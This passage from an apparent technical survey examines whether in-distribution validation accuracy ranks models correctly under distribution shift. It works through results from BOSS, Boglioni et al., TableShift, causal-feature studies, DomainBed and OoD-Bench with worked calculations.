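Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, used their benchmark BOSS to study a wider range of tasks. Each of its five tasks has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. They chose OOD datasets that differed in content from the ID data and caused large drops in performance, so BOSS provides little evidence of how common each pattern of ID and OOD performance is in ordinary use. To get models with different ID scores, they varied the model's size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the share of parameters trained.

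OOD scores most often rose linearly with ID scores. This happened on every OOD dataset for sentiment analysis and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on), and on most of those for detecting toxic comments. ID scores rank models well on these datasets, although OOD scores rose more slowly than ID scores.

For question answering, the line had a bend, with OOD scores rising slowly at first and then much faster, as on DROP. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts and only later learn the task itself. The bend doesn't change the order of the models, but beyond it a small lead in validation score can mean a large lead in OOD score.

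In natural language inference, OOD accuracy mostly followed a V shape, falling at first as ID accuracy rose and then recovering. Yuan and colleagues think that models of moderate ability get better at detecting word overlap, which misleads them on the OOD data, while stronger models learn to ignore it. If every model under serious consideration is past the turning point, validation accuracy still ranks them correctly. The evidence for the V is weak in their main example because accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool models, stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

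On one pair of datasets, OOD performance fell as ID accuracy rose, across the whole range of ID accuracy. The ID data were comments from the Civil Comments platform, and the OOD set, AdvCivil, contained comments that an algorithm had altered to fool a model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models with higher ID accuracy rely more on cues that the alterations remove.

Their results for models without fine-tuning suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, given examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. Those scores are roughly what one would expect if about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic, and T0-3B called nearly everything toxic while LLaMA-7B called nearly nothing toxic. Fine-tuned models may also have differed in how often they answered "toxic". If so, the change in class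 proportions would reverse their ranking, whether or not they used misleading cues.

Yuan and colleagues also found that small fine-tuned models generally beat large general-purpose ones on ID data but did worse on most OOD data. On Amazon reviews, the ID data for sentiment analysis, a fine-tuned T5 model scored 90.9% and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.6% without any examples. On DynaSent, which includes sentences written to mislead models, T5 scored 47.4% and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5%, so choosing between them by ID accuracy would have meant 27 points lower accuracy. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may be different now. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the large models' pretraining data may have included some of the test data.

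### Preprints from a later period

The shifts in HANS and AdvCivil are deliberate, but the passage of time can also reverse a ranking. In the WildTime-arXiv dataset, a model classifies scientific preprints into 172 categories based on their abstracts. The ID and OOD data come from different periods.

Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny with ERM and the same kinds of alternative methods as on Waterbirds. They again used ten seeds and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch. Models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, both across methods and across the seeds and epochs of each method. In their plot, ID accuracy ranges from roughly 44% to 54% and OOD accuracy from roughly 39% to 49%, but they give no correlation coefficient.

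The trade-off within methods matters more to developers, who often have to choose between saved versions of one model. If they keep the version with the best validation score, they can miss one that does better on later preprints.

Changing class frequencies are a plausible cause, though Teney and colleagues don't test why this happens. Suppose an abstract could belong to either of two categories, and the first is right for 70% of such abstracts in the earlier period and 30% in the later one. A model that always picks the first category gets 70% right ID and 30% OOD. A model that picks between the two at random gets 50% in both periods. The first model has the better validation score and the worse OOD score, even if both read the abstracts equally well.

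The trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can also depend on how much of the network a developer trains. Teney and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and found a minimal trade-off when they trained only a final layer on frozen features. The trade-off was more pronounced when they fine-tuned BERT-tiny itself.

### Newer language models

McCoy and colleagues used BERT, which is now several generations old. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) also studied natural language inference, but with two newer model families, OPT from 2022 and OLMo2 from 2024, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset, and tested it on the other and on six more datasets. They ran every experiment three times and kept the checkpoint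 with the best ID accuracy. All the tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

They don't report correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, but their averages for the seven models (four OPT, three OLMo2) allow a rough calculation. The next table gives Spearman's rho and the regret, in percentage points, from choosing the model with the highest average ID accuracy.

| OOD test set | Rho, tuned on MNLI | Regret | Rho, tuned on SNLI | Regret |
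|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI or MNLI, whichever was not used for tuning | 0.89 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 0.96 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| HANS | 0.93 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| SciTail | 0.43 | 0 | 0.54 | 16.1 |
| ANLI | 0.36 | 15.3 | 0.31 | 0 |
| PAWS | 0.04 | 18.3 | −0.11 | 0 |
| WNLI | −0.09 | 17.5 | −0.04 | 0 |

Because there are only seven models, most of these correlations are very uncertain. The regrets depend heavily on which of the two largest models ranks first. OPT-30B led OLMo2-32B by 89.0% to 87.4% after tuning on MNLI, a gap well within the variation between runs, but OLMo2-32B led after tuning on SNLI.

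The low correlations come largely from differences between the two families. PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. After fine-tuning on MNLI, OLMo2-7B scored 75.1% ID and 59.1% on PAWS, while OPT-30B scored 89.0% and 48.6%. As with image models trained on different data, ID accuracy can rank models reasonably well within a family but poorly across families.

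The high correlation on HANS after tuning on MNLI suggests that validation accuracy can rank models on HANS if they differ enough in quality. Copies of one model could still vary in HANS accuracy. The three runs of OPT-30B tuned on SNLI had nearly the same ID accuracy (96.1 ± 0.1%), but their accuracy on HANS was 58.8 ± 5.6%. This resembles the BERT result, although OPT-30B is several hundred times larger, but three runs are too few to show the full range.

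Boglioni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether success on one OOD test set predicts success on another. During each run, they measured accuracy on all eight datasets at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they calculated a quantity much like effective robustness for each OOD set, then correlated these values between pairs of OOD sets.

They found no consistent pattern across models. Accuracy on the same two OOD test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models didn't give stronger correlations. So when two checkpoints have the same validation accuracy, their accuracy on a single OOD dataset may not reliably show which will do better on a different one. Wenzel and colleagues got better results using held-out OOD data for image tasks, but they averaged over several datasets and compared separately trained networks rather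 than checkpoints.

This is only a partial retest of the BERT experiment. McCoy and colleagues used the full MNLI training set and 100 seeds, and they broke HANS down by category. Chance has more influence on what a model learns from at most 128 examples, so the variation could be smaller with full training. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the pretraining data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets. If one family's data did, its lead on those sets might come from that exposure rather than better generalization.

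## Tabular records from other places and years

Many predictions in business and government start from a table with one row per person and one column per attribute. For example, an analyst might train a model on Californian census records to predict from a person's age, education, occupation and working hours whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, then apply it in Puerto Rico. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Because every column has a name, it's easier to find out what changed between the two places than it would be with pictures or text.

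Let $x$ be a person's recorded attributes and $y$ the outcome. Their joint distribution is

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

An X-shift is a change in $p(x)$, the mix of people in the data. A Y|X-shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the chance that a person with a given record has a high income.

An X-shift alone can change the ranking of models, as on Waterbirds, where only the mix of pictures changes. But a model that does better on every kind of person ranks higher whatever the mix of people.

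A Y|X-shift removes that protection because the best prediction for the same record can differ between the two places. Liu and colleagues expect such shifts to be more common in tabular data than in images. People label an image by what it shows, but a census record omits much of what determines income.

### A trend across fifteen tasks

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, including income in other US regions, hospital readmission and loan repayment. They compared 19 methods, tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each method on each task, and kept the setting with the best ID validation accuracy. Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. They concluded that improving ID accuracy is likely to improve OOD accuracy.

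The 0.81 correlation pools models from different tasks, a practice Wenzel and colleagues avoided in their image study. For example, three models might have ID accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92% on one task and OOD accuracies of 88%, 87% and 86%. On a harder task, all six figures might be 20 points lower. The correlation would be −1 within each task but 0.99 across both. The pooled correlation therefore doesn't measure how well validation accuracy ranks the candidates for one task.

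Gardner and colleagues explained over 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy by adding one more predictor, the change in how common the positive outcome is. That change is the same for every model on a task, so it helps predict how accurate the models will be but not which will be best. The four tasks with the largest change were also the outliers from the trend. Tuned tree-based models lost 11 to 34 points on these tasks, compared with 1.25 points on the income task.

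Their averages for each method are more useful for ranking. On the ten tasks with several training domains, standard models fell along one line, and methods designed for robustness fell along a parallel line at lower ID accuracy. The robust methods lost less accuracy under the shift because they started lower, and their OOD accuracy was no higher. A developer who chose by validation accuracy would have picked the standard models and, on average, given up no OOD accuracy.

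### The same task under two kinds of shift

Liu and colleagues looked at one pair of source and target at a time. For each, they trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, which makes 4,400 models. They then split the accuracy loss of a well-tuned model into a part due to X-shift and a part due to Y|X-shift. The split relies on a shared distribution,

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

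where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target distributions of the attributes. It gives weight only to kinds of people who are common in both places. If the model still does worse on target records after this reweighting, the relation between attributes and outcome must have changed.

The last column of the table gives the share of model pairs that have the same order in-distribution and out-of-distribution, calculated from $R^2$ assuming a rising trend and normally distributed accuracies.

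| Outcome | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share due to Y\|X-shift | $R^2$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 | 64% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 | 71% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 | 75% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 | 71% |
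| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 | 56% |
| Public health insurance | New York state, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 | 83% |
| Income | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 | 87% |

The clearest comparison is between the two income rows. In the last row, Liu and colleagues created an X-shift by making one age group four times as common as the other in the source and reversing the proportions in the target. The models lost about as much accuracy under this shift as in Puerto Rico, but their order was much more stable. As on DomainNet and SVIRO, the size of the loss poorly predicts whether the ranking will hold.

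The share of the loss due to Y|X-shift is also only a rough guide to $R^2$. The taxi rides have the highest share, yet their $R^2$ is higher than that of the other four rows where Y|X-shift dominates. Only two rows have mainly X-shift, and one of them is artificial.

Large Y|X-shifts (changes in how the label depends on the features) are common in these data. Among the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, 87% owed over half the drop to Y|X-shift. That share might differ for pairs with smaller drops.

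For Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues also tried selecting settings by accuracy on the worst subgroup of source records, or by the smallest gap between subgroups. Neither did noticeably better than plain validation accuracy, whereas oracle selection improved the tree-based models and the methods that optimize for a worst case. Worst-class accuracy helped on Waterbirds because the source data contained some mismatched birds, but the Californian source records can't show how Puerto Rican employers pay.

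### A column that validation accuracy undervalues

A developer also has to decide which columns to use. Liu and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico and found that the relation between attributes and income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey.

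They retrained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, with the column included. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 81.5% in California and from 71.8% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico. A difference of 0.1 points is too small to detect reliably with a validation set of a few thousand Californian records, so a developer who wanted a simpler model might well have left the column out and lost about 8 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico.

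The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota, so its usefulness depended on the target. Knowledge of the two places suggested including the column, which validation accuracy could not do.

### Causal features against all features

Causal theory suggests a general rule for choosing columns, which is to keep only the causes of the outcome. Suppose the data record every cause, and a shift can change the features in any way but leaves the mechanism that produces the outcome alone. Then the predictor based on the causes has the smallest worst-case error:

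$$\theta^{\mathrm{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right],$$

where $Q$ ranges over all the distributions that such shifts can produce.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the rule on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used published research and expert advice to sort the columns by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and current smoking, which may affect diabetes but may also result from it. High blood pressure and heart disease were classed as anti-causal because diabetes contributes to them.

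For each set of features, they tuned a range of methods by ID validation accuracy, training 42,000 models for the main comparison. On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both ID and OOD, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than always predict the more common outcome.

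So choosing between the causal features and all features by ID accuracy gives the right answer, with no measurable regret. Choosing the model with the smallest accuracy drop would have been a worse rule. On hospital mortality, the causal models had a smaller drop than the models with all features, but only because the causal models predicted the same outcome for everyone.

This is an easy ranking test, however, since for income it compares four causal columns with all 23. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. None did significantly better OOD than the full set, except for a few on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil at a new school will answer a question correctly. Those few all lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so here a causal feature hurt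 OOD performance.

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all the features may work. If two places have the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of a high income in both, the best possible prediction for each person is the same in both places. Methods such as boosted trees often get close to that prediction on tabular data, and extra columns help them do so. Even anti-causal features improved OOD accuracy when added to the causal features, in all five tasks that had them.

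*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reported a similar result for intensive-care patients. It introduced a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome, but a version that used all the inputs generalized even better.

### How causal the features were, and how severe the shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. On the income task, birthplace and race were labeled causal, yet their relation to income changed a lot between domains, while many non-causal features hardly changed. A true causal mechanism should stay the same, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded causes were interfering. In their view, the experiment shows that the theory's assumptions failed, not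 that causal prediction doesn't work.

Nastl and Hardt largely agree that the assumptions are unrealistic for such data and say their results don't contradict the theory. They see this as a reason for advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. They also note that causal effects can vary by place. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

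To check for mislabelled features, the researchers removed each causal feature in turn and added single features to the arguably causal set, which didn't change the conclusion. The 500 random subsets don't depend on causal labels, but 23 columns have more than eight million subsets, so the sample could have missed a small stable set.

Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the shifts were too weak to reveal the benefit of causal features. They simulated an outcome

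$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the other features and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. In the source, $s = 1$. The model with all features did better on a target with $s = 1$, and the causal model did better with $s = -1$. (The formula adds $\mathbf{r}$ directly to $y$, so it really illustrates a changing relation, whatever its causal status.)

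The point where the order changes is easy to work out. If the features in $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with variance 1 and $\mathbf{b}$ has length 1, the mean squared errors on the target are

$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2, \qquad \text{causal only: } 1 + s^2.$$

On source data, the model with all features has an error of 1 and the other model has an error of 2, so validation always favours all features. Using all features remains the right choice until the relation has lost half its strength. At $s = -1$, the errors are 5 and 2, so the ranking reverses, as it does on Colored MNIST.

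In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features won only when the shift was strong. The income task is a mild test, since accuracy fell by only 1.25 points. But accuracy on ASSISTments fell by 34 points and the full feature set still beat the causal set, so a large drop in accuracy isn't enough for causal features to win. The shift has to damage the non-causal relations in particular.

### When a proxy helps and when it hurts

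Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain these mixed results by causes that the data don't record. A non-causal column can stand in for a missing cause, and whether it helps depends on what the shift changes. In their example,

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

The outcome $Y$ has a recorded cause, $C_2$, and an unrecorded cause, $C_1$. $X$ is a proxy for $C_1$. All four independent terms have mean 0 and variance 1.

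Zuo and Wang trained on a mixture of shifted environments. The arithmetic is simpler with unshifted training data, where the best linear prediction is $C_2$ without the proxy and $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$ with it. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Target | Causal feature only | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ moves by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to $C_2$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
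| Noise with variance 4 added to $X$ | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Validation picks the model with the proxy, and that is the right choice in every row except the last. When the hidden cause changes, the proxy becomes even more useful because it reflects part of the change. The proxy makes predictions worse only when something large disturbs the proxy itself, such as a major change in how a survey question is asked. In this example, the added noise needs a variance above 2, which raises the variance of $X$ from 3 to more than 5.

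A developer with unlabelled records from the target could notice that increase. Zuo and Wang's method fits a predictor for each subset of columns, then uses many labelled training environments to learn which subset works best given the columns' standard deviations and correlations. In a new place, it computes those statistics from the unlabelled records and chooses a subset. The training environments must include some in which the proxy fails.

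Unlabelled records aren't always enough to determine which model is better. If the noise with variance 4 affects $C_1$ instead of $X$, the recorded columns have exactly the same distribution as in the last row of the table. But the errors are 6.0 without the proxy and 2.5 with it, so the opposite choice is correct.

On real data, choosing columns for each environment helped only a little. Zuo and Wang predicted the logarithm of income in US states left out of training. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary least squares on all columns, and this difference is small compared with the variation between groups of states. For hourly bike rentals in Washington, predicted from the weather with each day as an environment, their method lowered the error from 35.08 to 33.78. A method that keeps only columns with a stable relation to rentals found none, so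 it predicted the average every time and had an error of 47.44.

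## DomainBed and the comparison of training methods with ERM

On tabular data, methods designed to withstand distribution shift performed little or no better than standard ones. Earlier research on images had found something similar, after a decade in which papers on domain generalization reported steady progress. On PACS, the best published average accuracy rose from 69.2% in 2017 to 84.5% in 2019. But the papers used different networks and image augmentation, and some didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so readers couldn't tell whether a higher accuracy came from a better method or only from better tuning.

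Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. In the July 2020 version, they tested ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets, each with three to six domains. (The published version covers fourteen methods, by Ye and colleagues' count.) They held out one domain at a time as the target, trained on the others and averaged accuracy over the targets. For every method and target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter configurations, then chose among them once by ID validation accuracy and once by oracle selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new configurations, starting weights and data splits. In total they trained 45,900 networks, including some for leave-one-domain-out validation, another selection rule, which scores each configuration on source domains left out of training.

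With ID validation, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the target domains. CORAL, the best of the other methods, averaged 67.2%, a lead about as large as its standard error. With oracle selection, ERM averaged 68.9% and the best method, MMD, averaged 69.4%. ERM also beat the best published averages on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network (a ResNet-50), strong augmentation and careful tuning. The other methods might gain from the same improvements, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers.

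### What oracle selection adds on each dataset

The table shows ERM's accuracy on each dataset. Its last two columns give the best other method's lead over ERM, in percentage points. Luck inflates these leads a little, since each one comes from the best of eight methods.

| Dataset | ERM, ID validation | ERM, oracle | Best lead over ERM, ID validation | Best lead over ERM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
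| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 52.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita but only 0.4 on DomainNet. This fits what Wenzel and colleagues found on the same datasets, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy on DomainNet but showed no useful trend on Terra Incognita. The gain also varies within each dataset. Oracle selection adds 9.1 points at one of Terra Incognita's four camera locations and 1.0 at another, and nearly all of the gain on PACS comes from the cartoon domain.

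These differences only approximate selection regret. On Office-Home, the oracle scores lower than ID validation, but true regret can't be negative, because the best candidate is at least as good as the chosen one. One reason is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle to the final version of each network but let ID validation use earlier versions, which may be better. The oracle selection also uses a fifth of the target data, and the reported score comes from the rest, so a configuration may be selected because it happens to do well on that fifth. Both effects lower the oracle's score, so the true regret over all saved versions is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests. The scores are also noisy, since they come from only three repetitions. Almost the whole drop on Office-Home comes from the art images, where ID validation scores 62.7 ± 1.1 and the oracle 61.2 ± 1.4.

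### How validation can turn a method back into ERM

On Colored MNIST, whether any method looks better than ERM depends on the selection rule. With ID validation, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scores 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With the oracle, IRM scores 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

A plausible explanation starts from the way such methods work. IRM, CORAL and several others minimize a sum of two terms,

$$L(f) = L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f) + \lambda\,P(f),$$

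where $P$ penalizes some difference between the source domains and the developer has to choose the weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, training is plain ERM. Suppose the penalty removes a feature that predicts the source labels. A larger $\lambda$ then lowers validation accuracy, so a developer who selects by validation accuracy will tend to choose a small one. The result is close to an ERM model, whatever name the training method has.

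IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every source domain. In the practical version that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, the penalty for $m$ source domains is

$$P(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{d}{dw}\,R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $R_e(wf)$ is the loss in domain $e$ after multiplying the model's outputs by $w$. Multiplying by more than 1 makes the model more confident, and multiplying by less than 1 makes it less confident. The penalty is zero if neither change would reduce the loss in any domain.

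Colored MNIST is simple enough to calculate this by hand. A model that uses only colour does best on the pooled data by always predicting with 85% confidence, which is too low for one training domain and too high for the other, so its penalty is about 0.0075. A model that uses only shape can predict with 75% confidence, which is right for both domains, so its penalty is zero. The average log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is 0.42 for the colour model and 0.56 for the shape model. The colour model therefore has the lower total loss (log loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty) until $\lambda$ reaches about 19, above which the shape model does.

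DomainBed draws IRM's $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. In this simplified comparison, about 12 of 20 configurations would produce the shape model and 8 the colour model. ID validation selects the colour model because it is more accurate on source data, while the oracle selects the shape model.

The actual scores are similar. With the reversed colour domain as the target, IRM gets 10.1% with ID validation and 65.2% with the oracle. When that domain is one of the sources instead, colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled source images. Shape then predicts the label better than colour on validation data too, and every method scores between 71% and 74% without oracle selection. Validation accuracy fails on this dataset only when the spurious correlation has the same direction in all the sources.

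CORAL fails for a different reason. It penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. About half the digits in both training domains are red, so a network that uses only colour has the same feature mean and covariance in both, and CORAL does not penalize it. Even with oracle selection, CORAL's accuracy on the reversed domain is 29.4%, no better than ERM's, because a selection rule can only find a model that uses shape if training produces one. DANN and C-DANN are adversarial methods that train the network to produce features from which a second network cannot identify the domain. DANN matches the overall distribution of features between domains and scores 29.3%. C-DANN matches the distribution within each class, where the share of red digits does differ between domains, so it penalizes a network that uses only colour, and it scores 40.5%.

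Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the range of penalty weights they searched but not the weights selected under each rule, so the explanation of IRM's result is inferred from its scores. ERM's result complicates that explanation, because oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain from 10.0% to 30.0% even though ERM has no penalty to weaken. Presumably some combinations of learning rate and batch size leave a network less reliant on colour. Up to 20 of the 55 points that IRM gains could come from such settings rather than from $\lambda$.

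### A corrupted column in hospital records

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers used the first 48 hours of intensive-care patients' records to predict whether the patients would die in hospital, training models on three regions of the United States and testing them on the South. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

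Of the penalty weights tested, those near zero did best in the South. This is only weak support for a developer whose validation data favoured a small weight, because the South was hardly out of distribution. ERM trained on the other regions scored 0.879 there, and a model trained on Southern patients scored 0.852. When there is no harmful feature to remove, a penalty can only lower accuracy, and it can do so substantially if the share of patients who die differs between regions. In these data the share is 9.4% in the Midwest and 14.4% in the West, so any feature that predicts death has a different average in the two regions, and CORAL would penalize it.

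Zhang and colleagues then added a harmful feature, a column that copies the outcome but is wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the South. Another group of patients, for whom the column is wrong half the time, served as a separate validation domain. They tried ten configurations of each method and repeated the search five times.

| Selected on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
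| Held-out patients from the training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Separate validation domain | 0.678 | 0.733 |

With ID validation, both methods do far worse than guessing. With validation on the separate domain, both rise most of the way to the roughly 0.87 that ERM reaches without the added column. The selection rule makes a difference of nearly 0.4, and the training method about 0.05.

This supports the general claim that ID validation selects models that depend on a spurious feature. It gives little support to the explanation based on penalty weights, however, because ERM gains almost as much as IRM (0.373 versus 0.386). Choosing a different ERM model, perhaps one with another learning rate or an earlier stopping point, gives nearly all of the improvement.

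The separate domain worked so well because Zhang and colleagues had designed it to lie between the training regions and the South. They also used four real collections of chest X-rays, with the only non-American collection as the target. There, choosing models on a separate American collection lowered ERM's AUROC, averaged over eight diagnoses, from 0.862 to 0.845.

### Without Colored MNIST

If model selection were the main reason other methods only tie with ERM, they should outperform it with oracle selection. Averaged over all seven datasets, they seem to do slightly better. The next table repeats the averages without Colored MNIST.

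| Method | Seven datasets, ID validation | Seven datasets, oracle | Without Colored MNIST, ID validation | Without Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
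| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 69.6 |

IRM drops from second place with oracle selection to last with ID validation. On the remaining six datasets, CORAL has the best oracle average, 71.0% to ERM's 70.7%, the same 0.3-point lead as with ID validation. ERM's parity on these datasets therefore can't be due to selection alone, since even a developer who selected models using labelled target images would have gained almost nothing by switching methods.

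Poor model selection can hide a method's advantage over ERM only if it lowers that method's accuracy more than ERM's. Terra Incognita shows this most clearly because selection matters a lot there, yet the oracle raises ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points and that of the eight other methods by 3.0 to 6.3. Poor selection does hide an advantage for IRM on Colored MNIST and, to a small extent, for DANN and C-DANN on VLCS, where they lead ERM by more than 2 points under the oracle and by about 1 with ID validation.

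The DomainNet results also don't fit the explanation that validation always turns IRM back into ERM by selecting a small penalty weight, since IRM gets 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. Oracle selection raises IRM only to 36.0%. The size of the hyperparameter search may explain the gap. Only a sixth of IRM's random penalty weights fall below 1, or about three configurations in 20, and those three would also need a good learning rate and batch size. ERM can use all 20 configurations to find these. A method with an extra hyperparameter can therefore lose to ERM in a search of fixed size even when it includes ERM as a special case.

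A more likely reason for the tie is the kind of shift in these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domain changes how images relate to labels in Colored MNIST, but mostly changes what the images look like in the other six. Ye and colleagues' estimates in *OoD-Bench* agree for the datasets they included. Diversity shift dominates PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the Camelyon17 tissue slides, while correlation shift dominates Colored MNIST, a modified version of CelebA, and NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

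Under diversity shift, penalizing features that vary between photographs and paintings does not obviously help a model learn the features it needs for sketches. Where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, as on DomainNet and Office-Home, a penalty that lowers ID accuracy will usually lower OOD accuracy too. A small penalty weight is then the right choice, and developers who select the weight by validation accuracy will end up close to ERM.

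### Fifteen methods and two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on these two groups of datasets. They used a ResNet-18 because they expected a smaller network to leave more room for differences between methods. On the diversity-shift group, ERM averaged 70.5% and the best method 71.1%. Ye and colleagues selected models by ID validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and on a separate OOD validation set for Camelyon17.

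For correlation shift, they thought ID validation might be improper, so they used the oracle for Colored MNIST and CelebA and a separate OOD validation set for NICO.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 74.3 |

On CelebA, IRM does worse than ERM, even though models are selected using target labels and the data contain a strong spurious correlation. Under the penalty explanation, IRM should have a large advantage in these conditions. The differences on NICO are within about one or two standard errors. No method beat ERM consistently in both groups, and Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

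Zhang and colleagues suggest why a method might succeed on artificial data but fail on real data. Artificial datasets often have a single spurious variable that clearly differs between the training domains. Real spurious features are subtler, there may be many of them, and a few hospitals or photo collections may not differ enough to reveal them. When they added noise to patients' recorded weight, larger differences between the training regions improved nearly every method, including ERM.

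Small differences between methods are not very reliable in any of these comparisons. MLDG simulates a shift during training by holding back some source domains. With ID validation on PACS, it came within 1 point of ERM in DomainBed but trailed ERM by 8.5 points in *OoD-Bench*. The two studies differ in network, augmentation and several training details, and such choices can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice between most methods does.

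### Studies that discard models with lower ID accuracy

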